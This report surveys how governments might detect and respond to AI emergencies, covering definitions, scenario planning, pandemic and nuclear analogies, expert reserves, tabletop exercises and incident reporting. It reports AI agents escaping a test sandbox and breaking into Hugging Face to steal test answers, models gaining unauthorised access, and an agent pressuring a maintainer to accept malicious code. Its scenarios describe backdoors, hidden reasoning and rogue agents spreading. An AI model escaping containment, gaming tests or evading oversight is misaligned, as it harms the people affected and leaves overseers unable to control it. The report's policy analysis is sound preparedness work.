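# AI emergency preparedness: how governments can detect and respond to an acute AI crisis

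## What AI emergency preparedness is and what it borrows from other fields

AI emergency preparedness is a government's ability to detect a fast-moving threat from an AI system, warn those in authority, and act in time. The name comes from Wasil, Smith and colleagues' *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). *AI Emergency Preparedness* argues that the US federal government already prepares for terrorist attacks and pandemics without knowing when the next one will come, and could prepare for AI emergencies in much the same way.

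Most AI policy aims to prevent harm. Legislators propose licences for the largest models, and companies test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Emergency planners assume that some of those measures will fail. They set up a phone line that a competent person answers, write a plan, settle who may order what, and rehearse to find out whether any of it works. Fire safety is divided in roughly the same way, with building codes to reduce the risk of fire and fire brigades to respond when one starts.

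### What counts as an emergency

Wasil and colleagues concentrate on three kinds of event. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. The second is theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. The third is large-scale misuse, such as using a model to develop a biological weapon. They also sketch some stranger cases, including a company whose leaders use their own AI system to overpower the government, and a war that starts because one nuclear power fears that another's AI will undermine its deterrent. These events are emergencies because officials might have days or weeks to act. AI could do as much damage slowly, for instance through job losses, but legislatures would have time to debate a response.

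Loss of control is harder to define than theft or misuse. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Because the results need only be "potentially" catastrophic, officials can apply the term before a catastrophe has happened.

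*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some writers think only a system more intelligent than humans could escape control, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Others, including RAND, write about loss of oversight instead. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, uses "loss of control" only for cases with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for cases where control could be regained.

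The choice of definition affects which incidents count. A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes in its definition any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Read literally, that covers a coding assistant that deletes the wrong folder. A definition that requires control to be gone with no clear way back would exclude the same mishap, because the user can switch the assistant off.

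Apollo's answer is to grade the outcomes. The team reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios, as Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recounts, then placed each by severity (how many people it hurts, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). That gave three bands:

- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
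- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: permanent and maximally severe, meaning human extinction.

An emergency plan is most useful for incidents in Apollo's middle band, since a deviation rarely needs a national response and nobody can respond after an extinction. But severity and persistence describe how an event turned out, which an official reading the first report doesn't yet know. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Apollo's bands give officials a better vocabulary but don't supply those thresholds, and Stix and colleagues themselves caution against treating the boundaries as exact.

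### Inventing a crisis to find the gaps

The method in the 2024 paper is a version of scenario analysis, a planning technique that militaries and companies have long used. Wasil and colleagues pick a threat and write a plausible story about it, with details such as how capable the AI system is, how cautious its developer is and what officials already believe. Then they work through how the federal government would detect the threat, how it would respond or prevent it, and where it would fall short. The stories rest on five assumptions:

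1. AI progress could accelerate rapidly once AI systems can do AI research themselves.
2. AI systems could develop capabilities that threaten national security, partly because useful skills such as software engineering are also useful to attackers.
3. The most powerful systems could be agents that pursue goals and hold an internal model of the world.
4. Capabilities could grow faster than the techniques for controlling them.
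5. Developers may be unable to determine what goals those agents acquire.

Even if only a few of the five are true, there is something worth preparing for. If all five are false, some of the threats become considerably less likely.

In the first story, a company lets an AI system automate much of its AI research and loses control of the result. In the second, a foreign power steals the weights of a similar system, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months users find a cheap way around the safeguards against biological weapons.

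Wasil and colleagues divide the government's task into detection (officials receive information about the threat), escalation (officials recognise that it is serious and pass it to senior people) and response (the government intervenes in time). The division is useful because a government can fail at any one of these while doing well at the others. An executive order then in force required developers to report the results of safety tests, but detection could still fail because a company had no duty to tell anyone if its engineers noticed an alarming ability during training, outside any formal test. Escalation can fail even when the report arrives. A staffer may not know whom to call, or may reach a senior official who has never heard why an AI system that is good at AI research would be a security problem.

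Scenario analysis reveals gaps like these but does not measure how likely the scenario is. The missing phone number is a defect whether the chance of needing it is one in ten or one in ten thousand, but a budget office needs those odds to decide how much to spend on the phone line, or whether biological misuse deserves more money than loss of control. Wasil and colleagues call their scenarios "merely illustrative" and write that their takeover scenario, taken alone, "seems quite unlikely". Whoever writes a scenario also chooses which gaps it will expose, so a plan built around a crisis that takes weeks may do badly in one that takes an afternoon.

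Preparedness and prevention also overlap in the exercise. In the cases of stolen and published weights, Wasil and colleagues replace the response step with a discussion of prevention, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Most of the emergency plan for these cases therefore has to be carried out before the weights are stolen or published.

### The borrowed models at work

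#### The White House pandemic office

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) through the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022. The reasoning was that an outbreak involves many departments, so someone close to the president should keep the plans, track the threats and decide who does what. Wasil and colleagues took the office as an inspiration for a similar one for AI.

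OPPR did roughly that in its first years. A former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that it led the domestic response to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu, and mapped the government's investments in vaccines, treatments and tests to find gaps. The staff also wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks. The former leader says the team had more than 20 people, while NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports a peak of 15 in 2024.

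The second Trump administration inherited six staff members in the pandemic office. All of them had left by the end of June 2025, although the law still required the office. In early July 2026 the White House appointed one health official, Sara Brenner, to lead it. A former White House official told NOTUS that "you can't run" the office "as an army of one". At the end of November the health secretary named Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). It is unclear whether she will keep the pandemic post. Trump had also disbanded a similar unit in 2018, before Covid-19, as KVIA noted.

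The White House disputes that anything essential has been lost. A spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils now handle pandemic preparedness together. Former officials disagree. One pointed to a 2025 executive order that set deadlines of up to 180 days for new guidelines on risky pathogen research. A year later the guidelines were still unfinished, in this official's view because the people responsible kept leaving. Most of these critics spoke anonymously and some had worked in the office, so their view of its importance should be discounted somewhat. The staffing record doesn't depend on their opinion, though, and it is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy the model. The statute preserved the office on paper but none of its staff, and although the playbook went to the National Security Council, the people who had practised with it left.

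#### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at US nuclear plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two. They normally read the control room's logbooks, watch operators run tests and repairs, check that the plant has fixed earlier problems, and ask employees about any concerns. When something goes wrong, they give the agency its first assessment. Inspectors may become lenient with people they work beside for years, so the agency limits them to seven years at one plant and discourages them from joining social activities with plant staff.

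The programme has proved much more durable than OPPR, though parts of it are being cut. In March 2026 the commissioners adopted changes that, together with other efficiencies, cut baseline inspection hours by 38% but kept the two resident inspectors at each plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts by citing 25 years of improving safety performance and inspections that rarely found anything. While the cuts were still a proposal, an NRC staffer told CNN that inspectors had caught significant problems the plants had missed. Both sides can draw on decades of inspection records, which an AI inspectorate would not have when it started. It would also lack the settled body of federal safety requirements that a nuclear inspector checks a plant against.

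#### Open sources in counter-terrorism

Counter-terrorism analysts often don't know who is planning an attack, but they can watch for traces that planning leaves in public. Similar programmes track purchases to spot military build-ups. Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring the forums and newsletters where people discuss AI breakthroughs, and looking for sudden large purchases of AI hardware. Tracking purchases looks like the stronger idea, because a data centre's worth of chips is hard to hide, whereas a dangerous AI ability may exist inside a company for months before anyone outside knows about it.

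#### FEMA's National Preparedness System

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the most general of these models. The Congressional Research Service's *National Preparedness* calls its approach "all-hazards", meaning that planners build capabilities they can use in many kinds of disaster rather than a separate system for each. FEMA's *National Preparedness System* describes a six-step cycle in which planners assess the risks, estimate what capabilities they need, build them, coordinate their plans with other organisations, test the result in exercises, and revise. Communities also go through the process and report which threats they expect and where they fall short.

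AI could enter this cycle as one more hazard, but Wasil and colleagues noted that the 2023 National Preparedness Report left it out. When FEMA (2023) promoted that report, it highlighted cyber security, building codes and household readiness. The executive summary of FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024), by contrast, warns that adversaries can use AI for larger cyberattacks and more believable influence campaigns, and that AI could make it easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These are all risks of misuse, and the summary does not mention loss of control.

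The system might be slow here partly because people tend to list threats they have experienced, and nobody has experienced a large AI emergency. In their own reports since 2020, the communities have listed pandemics as a likely hazard more often than floods or earthquakes, probably because of Covid-19.

### How far the comparisons hold

Borrowing from other fields makes the most sense when planners face a rare, severe event with unknown timing. Nobody knows which virus will cause the next pandemic, but governments can still stockpile supplies, assign roles and rehearse. Much of this applies unchanged to AI, because a confused chain of command is a problem in any crisis.

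The first difference between AI and the hazards in other fields is how much access governments have to them. Health officials can study a virus as soon as they have a sample, because no company owns it. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, owns both the hazard and most of the knowledge about it. Private companies also own nuclear plants, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can put inspectors in their control rooms. In 2024, the government institutes that tested AI models saw only what companies chose to share. This suggests that the obstacle is legal access rather than private ownership.

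Speed is a harder problem. An outbreak usually grows over weeks. The loss-of-control scenario in the 2024 paper unfolds over a few days to a few months, and its immediate response covers the first 48 hours. But software can act across many networks within minutes, and a committee that needs two hours to assemble would then be too late. Any response needed that fast must either run automatically or rely on authority delegated beforehand.

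Officials may also struggle to tell whether AI is causing a crisis. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. AI was not involved, but an AI emergency could look much the same in its first hours, and it would need a different response from a hostile hack or an ordinary outage. Testing is also less reassuring for AI than for a power plant. Somani and colleagues warn that models may operate differently in testing environments, whereas inspecting a reactor does not change how it runs.

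The clearest flaw in the nuclear comparison is that AI models can be copied. A regulator can shut down a reactor, which stays in one place, but a copied model can run anywhere with suitable computers, and shutting down the original doesn't stop the copies. Pandemics are a better guide here, since a virus also spreads by copying itself and early containment matters enormously. But a population can acquire immunity to a virus, and there is no obvious equivalent of immunity for stolen model weights.

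### Is the emergency framing speculative, or dangerous?

Sceptics regard loss of control as too speculative to plan for. Wasil and colleagues reply that governments can prepare for a threat without predicting its precise likelihood, as they already do in other fields, and can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation. Stix and colleagues, who take the threat seriously, expect vague definitions to feed the scepticism, because people will stop listening if officials "cry wolf" over minor malfunctions.

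The reply works for cheap measures such as training hotline staff, which is worth doing even if a call is unlikely. It works less well for expensive measures, because officials then have to rank AI against floods and pandemics, which requires some judgement of likelihood. FEMA itself tells planners to use the risk assessment to prioritise the threats with the highest probability or the gravest consequences. The claim about innovation is also too generous to the proposed programme, which includes measures that would certainly affect innovation, such as possible limits on publishing model weights and, in the extreme, nationalised AI development.

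Nationalisation also raises the worry about abuse. A government that can halt an AI company's work by declaring an emergency might declare one to punish a company it dislikes or to take a powerful technology for itself. A loose definition of an emergency would make this easier. The Hawley–Blumenthal wording only defines what the Department of Energy should evaluate, but if the same words activated emergency powers, almost any misbehaving program could serve as the pretext. The best reply is to set narrow triggers in advance, so that officials in a crisis apply an existing rule. Wasil and colleagues recommend such triggers but do not specify them. Abuse is a serious objection to shutdown powers, but much less so to interviews, hotlines and drills, which coerce nobody.

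## Planning, staffing and rehearsing before an emergency

A government can use its existing authority to put someone in charge, write plans, arrange for expert help and rehearse. China has the most developed preparations on paper. The United States has ordered the creation of a reserve of outside experts, and think tanks have run many of the country's rehearsals.

### Who takes charge

Wasil and colleagues want a new AI emergency preparedness office. Its staff would forecast which dangerous abilities AI systems will soon gain, talk regularly with frontier developers, write the emergency plans, coordinate other agencies and alert the president in a crisis. The office would employ both AI specialists and people from emergency management and defence, because a good machine-learning engineer may know little about threat modelling or planning.

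*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, favors building on existing institutions. It recommends making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department team that tests AI models, the lead agency for AI risks and giving it more money. The National Security Council and the White House science office would jointly lead a separate working group to coordinate national security policy.

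CAISI has the advantage that its staff already examine advanced models. But it had slightly over 20 people in late 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), and those same people would have to test models, write plans and answer calls. It is also part of a standards agency, which cannot give orders to the Pentagon or the FBI. An office close to the president could bring them together, but a later president could let that office lose its staff, as happened to the pandemic office.

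On balance, the CNAS arrangement looks more durable because CAISI's staff have useful work between emergencies. Its weak point is that the working group has two heads. In a crisis, one named person has to make the decision, or at least take it to the president.

### What a usable plan contains

For each scenario, Wasil and colleagues would have officials write down three things:

- a simple flowchart of what to do
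- contact details for people at AI companies, at the firms that rent out computing power and in the security agencies
- concrete guidance on the most important actions

They point to the Department of Transportation's emergency response guidebook as an example. The plan should also state the conditions that activate it.

Assigning duties is harder than compiling a contact list. Suppose a hostile state has hidden a backdoor in the AI system that defends the power grid. Government experts told the surge-capacity researchers that the task force would probably include the FBI, the intelligence director's office, the Energy Department, the cybersecurity agency CISA, CAISI, FEMA and two electricity oversight bodies. Someone has to decide beforehand which of them may tell the grid operators to switch the system off. Wasil and colleagues suggest written agreements between agencies, like those nuclear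 security officials already use.

### China's four phases

In February 2025 China's leadership issued a National Emergency Response Plan that lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security. Two months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response for AI. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take the listing as a sign that the authorities are thinking of catastrophes and not just faulty software. One entry on a list is weak evidence for that, but a government-backed safety framework updated the same year also names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

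The Chinese standards committee TC260 drafted a technical guide in December 2024 and issued it in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering, into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues define a "catastrophe" as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, a threshold they say matches the top tier of China's natural-disaster plan.

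The guide follows the four phases of China's general emergency law. The table lists existing measures alongside some of the additions Zhang and colleagues suggest.

| Phase | Existing rules and guidance | Suggested additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention and preparedness | Companies register public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, with safeguards planned for each |
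| Monitoring and early warning | The guide recommends automatic monitoring of what goes into and comes out of a model | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; a watch on data centres for AI systems that copy themselves |
| Response and rescue | The guide tells companies to act swiftly and proposes response protocols | Suspending access to a dangerous model or its hardware; calling in vetted outside experts |
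| Recovery and reconstruction | The guide tells companies to assess their own response | Investigations that don't assign blame; exercises that replay past incidents |

Much of this framework rests on guidance rather than law, and the existing security checks mainly cover content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues' main remedy is to make registration depend on a frontier safety policy, in which a developer states in advance which abilities would trigger which safeguards. They would also require tests for catastrophic risks. Voluntary efforts have been patchy. In a survey they cite, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

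Frontier safety policies mostly serve the first two phases. The authors acknowledge that response and recovery need other mechanisms. So these later phases, the core of emergency work, remain the least developed.

China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026 gave a small indication of how its authorities might respond to an emergency. The agent had spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important production data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. They acted fast, but they were dealing with software whose users answer to the state, which is a very different problem from a model copying itself across foreign data centres.

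### Australia and the United States

Australia's National AI Plan leaves AI incidents to the country's existing crisis framework. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that officials would then fall back on the cyber plan, which covers events that damage the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. But a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon without anyone breaching a system. The cyber plan would also put the cyber security minister in charge and might involve the wrong people in the response.

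They want a separate AI plan that says who may authorise each option, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or isolating the affected systems. They would also bring the operators of large AI data centres clearly under the law on critical infrastructure, so that the government knows who they are before an emergency. The argument for the existing framework is that officials already know it, and that writing a new plan for every technology would soon produce too many plans. Grundy and Sadler partly accept this, since they would keep the framework and add AI to its list of hazards, which seems a sensible compromise.

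The US has a similar problem with definitions. CNAS describes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a good foundation that leaves open who has the authority to carry it out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed in June, defines "AI incident response", but no operative section of the public text uses the phrase. The definition covers AI systems that malfunction, lose data or come under attack. It would not cover a model that works as intended while a terrorist uses it, and neither would Australia's cyber plan. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may go further.

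### Finding experts in time

Plans are of little use without people who understand the system that has gone wrong, and most of those people work outside government. The Institute for Law & AI wrote its surge-capacity report with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Cambridge ERA, two other research groups. "Surge capacity" means outside experts whom the government can bring in within days. The report describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years:

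1. A company releases a model that can work out secrets about US spy satellites from public information.
2. A military warning system raises false alarms, skips the required human checks and hides its reasoning.
3. A hostile state activates a backdoor in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure.
4. An AI agent built for espionage escapes during a test and spreads across the internet.
5. Hackers steal the weights of a model that is good at biological design and post them online.
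6. An attacker gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
7. A drug-discovery agent designs a toxic compound and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

In the power-grid version of the third crisis, operators notice odd fluctuations while the AI defender reports normal operation. The AI may be helping the attackers, but if the operators switch it off, they lose their best view of the grid during a possible attack. The outside experts would search the logs, look for the backdoor's trigger, design a way for humans to override the system and check whether other infrastructure has the same flaw.

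The list shows how varied the expertise would have to be. Few people know both AI and biology well, for instance, and two specialists can't develop a common language in the middle of an emergency. The list can't show how often a crisis would need AI experts, because the researchers chose only scenarios in which such experts could add substantial value.

#### Why it takes months

Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and each has a drawback. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can share the cost of a borrowed expert with the home institution, but they can't borrow from for-profit companies, which employ much of the talent. Agencies can appoint consultants from industry, but not to do work that regular employees already do. A third route, Schedule A, allows broader work but no cost-sharing, so an expert might take a large pay cut.

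Experts then need a security clearance. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes from six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can obtain the clearances that many crises would require, which excludes a large share of the AI experts in the country. Past drug use can disqualify others. Conflict-of-interest rules also deter experts, because few people will sell their company shares for a few weeks of government work.

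Suppose officials have 14 days to contain a dangerous AI system and need an expert with a Top Secret clearance. If hiring takes 90 days and the clearance takes 180, the expert arrives on day 180 if both start on the first day, or on day 270 if the clearance starts only after hiring ends. Even if the government halved both times, the expert would arrive no earlier than day 90. An expert who already has a clearance and a signed agreement might arrive on day 3, with 11 days left to work.

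The calculation overstates the problem for unclassified work, which an expert could begin at once without a clearance. But it shows why modest hiring reforms aren't enough and why the slow steps have to come before the crisis.

#### A reserve and its limits

The Institute for Law & AI and its partners recommend that agencies take stock of the experts they already have, create a national reserve corps, keep contractors on retainer, open new hiring routes to people in industry, speed up security clearances and train the staff who do the hiring. They think that, of these measures, only the reserve might be enough on its own. Its members would already have clearances, train together and have job protection like that of military reservists.

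The stocktaking is the obvious place to start because it is cheap and, according to interviewees, even the government has no complete list of its cleared AI security experts. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND could also help early, since they already employ people with clearances.

The White House adopted part of the idea in the June memorandum. It gave the government's personnel office 120 days, until early October 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts, but that wording doesn't require anyone to be ready by then. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the reserve untested and cited clearance times as one practical problem. The advocacy group ARI warns in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that the reserve has neither its own funding nor a basis in law, and wants Congress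 to supply both through the annual defence bill. The fate of the pandemic office suggests that funding matters more than a basis in law.

Even a well-funded reserve would have trouble with divided loyalties. The best person to examine a runaway model may work for the company that built it. That company will want its engineers working for it during the crisis, and the government may not want them investigating their own employer.

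### Rehearsing the decisions

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which people talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. RAND's AI centre says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of such simulations. Each of the published "Day After" exercises takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people usually play the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

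*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. The players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, for no known reason.

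Attribution mattered most. Players who suspected China wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, perhaps over Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in a broad coalition, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, the players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised.

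Players also found that they lacked basic tools. In all four runs they wanted to shut down the machines at greatest risk, but doubted that the government could do so or knew which machines to choose. In one run they realised the AI agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks they would need to coordinate anything. Players also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians should be ready to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

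These results are good evidence about what a plan should cover, because people from different agencies kept running into the same gaps, but weaker evidence about what a real government would do. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts, most of them senior. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of officials. The researchers also chose to emphasise loss of control in the scenario, so it is unsurprising that players were interested in fighting rogue AI. Players in RAND's scenario about AI and biological weapons had different priorities, including better disease surveillance and counterintelligence (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

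The format also hides some of the difficulty. Players learn the culprit's identity after one week because the script provides the answer, whereas real investigators might take months or never be sure. Players can also order a data centre to be isolated without finding out whether anyone there would answer the phone. To test that, officials need a drill in which staff make the calls and use the equipment. Wasil and colleagues recommend holding drills regularly and revising the plans afterwards. In their own exercises, Smith and colleagues plan to give future players a tool that earlier players wanted, such as rapid attribution, to see how much it helps.

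Governments have both observed and taken part in such exercises. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with people from government, universities and business, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. CNAS wants the US to hold regular exercises that include companies and non-profit groups, so that the people who would have to work together in an emergency have already met.

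### Agreements drafted in advance

In all four Robot Insurgency runs, the players concluded that they needed other countries, including China, but couldn't set up communication channels in time. They wanted a private line to Beijing on rogue AI that both sides would already have been using before the crisis. Wasil and colleagues propose unofficial talks between experts, agreed limits on dangerous uses of AI and a way to send urgent warnings between governments. In September 2024, prominent Chinese scientists also joined foreign colleagues in urging governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

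Governments could draft much of such an agreement before a crisis. It could specify who calls whom, what technical evidence they share and which data centres each country would isolate on request. Smaller countries need such an agreement at least as much as larger ones. Grundy and Sadler point out that in many plausible crises the model, the company and the computers would all be outside Australia.

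Trust is difficult because a government that had launched an AI cyberattack could use the same line to blame a rogue system and ask its victim to hold back. The RAND players felt this tension, since they also wanted ways to deter rivals from exploiting the chaos. An agreement would therefore be much more useful if it required each side to give the other evidence it could check.

### The companies' plans for the day after

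Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe, according to the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

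The insiders' forecast is anonymous opinion and should carry little weight as a prediction. The companies' planning is more informative. According to Curi, it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. Companies are entitled to make their case, and they know the technology best. But a legislature in a hurry tends to use whatever text is ready, so if officials haven't drafted their own measures by then, they may end up working from the industry's drafts.

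## Detecting a threat and getting the warning to decision-makers

The first people to notice a dangerous ability in an AI system usually work for the company that built it. Officials can interview those people, take their calls, place inspectors at the company, test the models, require reports, or watch how the models behave in public use. An incident in July 2026 tested several of these channels at once.

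On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to an isolated environment with no internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, and OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily. There is no public sign that any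 government noticed first.

### Hearing from people inside the companies

Wasil and colleagues suggest that officials interview researchers at the top three to five AI developers, perhaps monthly. Officials would ask which new abilities impressed or worried the staff, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and what safety plans the company had. Interviews could catch things that no formal test measures, such as a sudden jump in the pace of work, but they would miss whatever staff don't know or won't say, and anything that happens soon after the last visit. No US agency appears to run such a programme.

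A hotline is better for urgent news if the caller knows the number and the person answering understands the problem. The FBI, CISA and the Department of Homeland Security already take reports of cybercrime, attacks on infrastructure and suspicious activity. Wasil and colleagues propose adding staff who can recognise an AI emergency. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, *SB 53*, requires the state's emergency services office to set up a way for developers and the public to report serious AI incidents, but this does not guarantee that a trained person will read a report the same night.

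Some callers also risk their jobs. In an open letter quoted by Wasil and colleagues, former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many AI risks aren't illegal. California's AI law now includes whistleblower protection, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Even a well-protected employee has to decide whether a concern is worth risking their career, so this channel probably works better for flagrant cases than for ambiguous early signs.

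### Inspectors, auditors and tests

An inspector based at the company, like those at nuclear plants, wouldn't have to wait for someone to report a problem. Wasil and colleagues propose letting inspectors attend staff meetings and see security-relevant information. Inspectors could then notice a safety team losing an argument with management weeks before anything counted as an incident. But they would miss discussions the company kept from them, and they might not understand the research as AI systems did more of it.

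The US has no such inspectors. The closest thing is an accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Auditors may well find problems that staff have overlooked. But the company chooses and pays them, and a government that wants early warning needs them to have a duty to notify it.

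Model testing can catch specific abilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens, before a model reaches the public. Government testers may now see more than they did in 2024. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic spying, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei doesn't name the sources for this, and outsiders can't easily assess a secret review.

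Tests also miss a lot. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Anyone can modify an open-source model after its release without being monitored. Testing can also cause incidents. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 17 unsanctioned actions by AI agents during its own cyber tests. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

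Developers' records can reveal problems that nobody noticed at the time. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The earliest had happened in April, about three months before it was found, so the records were useful for investigation but not as a warning.

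### What companies have to report

The US reporting rules described in the 2024 paper came from President Biden's 2023 executive order and covered developers' training plans, security measures and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that federal policy now relies on self-regulation. The remaining US duties come from the states.

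California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

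Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met all of these conditions. The agents got around their restrictions, but it is unclear whether they deceived anyone or just used every available means to solve the task. It is even harder to argue that stealing test answers demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A California emergency official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. The definition is somewhat circular, because a company must establish that an incident was deceptive and dangerous before it has to file the report that would help others determine whether it was.

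The reporting deadlines are also long for an emergency. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type. State reports have to include little more than a date and a short summary. California can pass the reports it receives to the federal government. It also requires large developers to send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but they arrive periodically and describe only the assessments a company chose to make.

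#### Deciding in advance what counts as an incident

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk, broken down into specific claims, each supported by evidence. The developer would then have to report any event that weakens one of those claims.

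Suppose a developer claims its model can't help an unskilled attacker break into a power company, citing tests in which the model refused every such request. A researcher then finds a phrase that makes the model comply. Nobody has attacked anything, so the incident would probably fall outside the state laws. Under Ortega's scheme, the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the problem. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, demand access to the model to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to fix the same weakness. Ortega bases these powers on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

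The proposal is attractive because the company makes the hard judgement before the crisis, when it has time. But companies might write vague cases, because a vague claim is difficult to weaken, so someone in government would have to reject poor ones. The proposal also covers only models that the public can already use, though Ortega notes that companies could write cases for internal models too. That looks essential after the July 2026 breach, because one of the models involved was unreleased and would have had no case to weaken.

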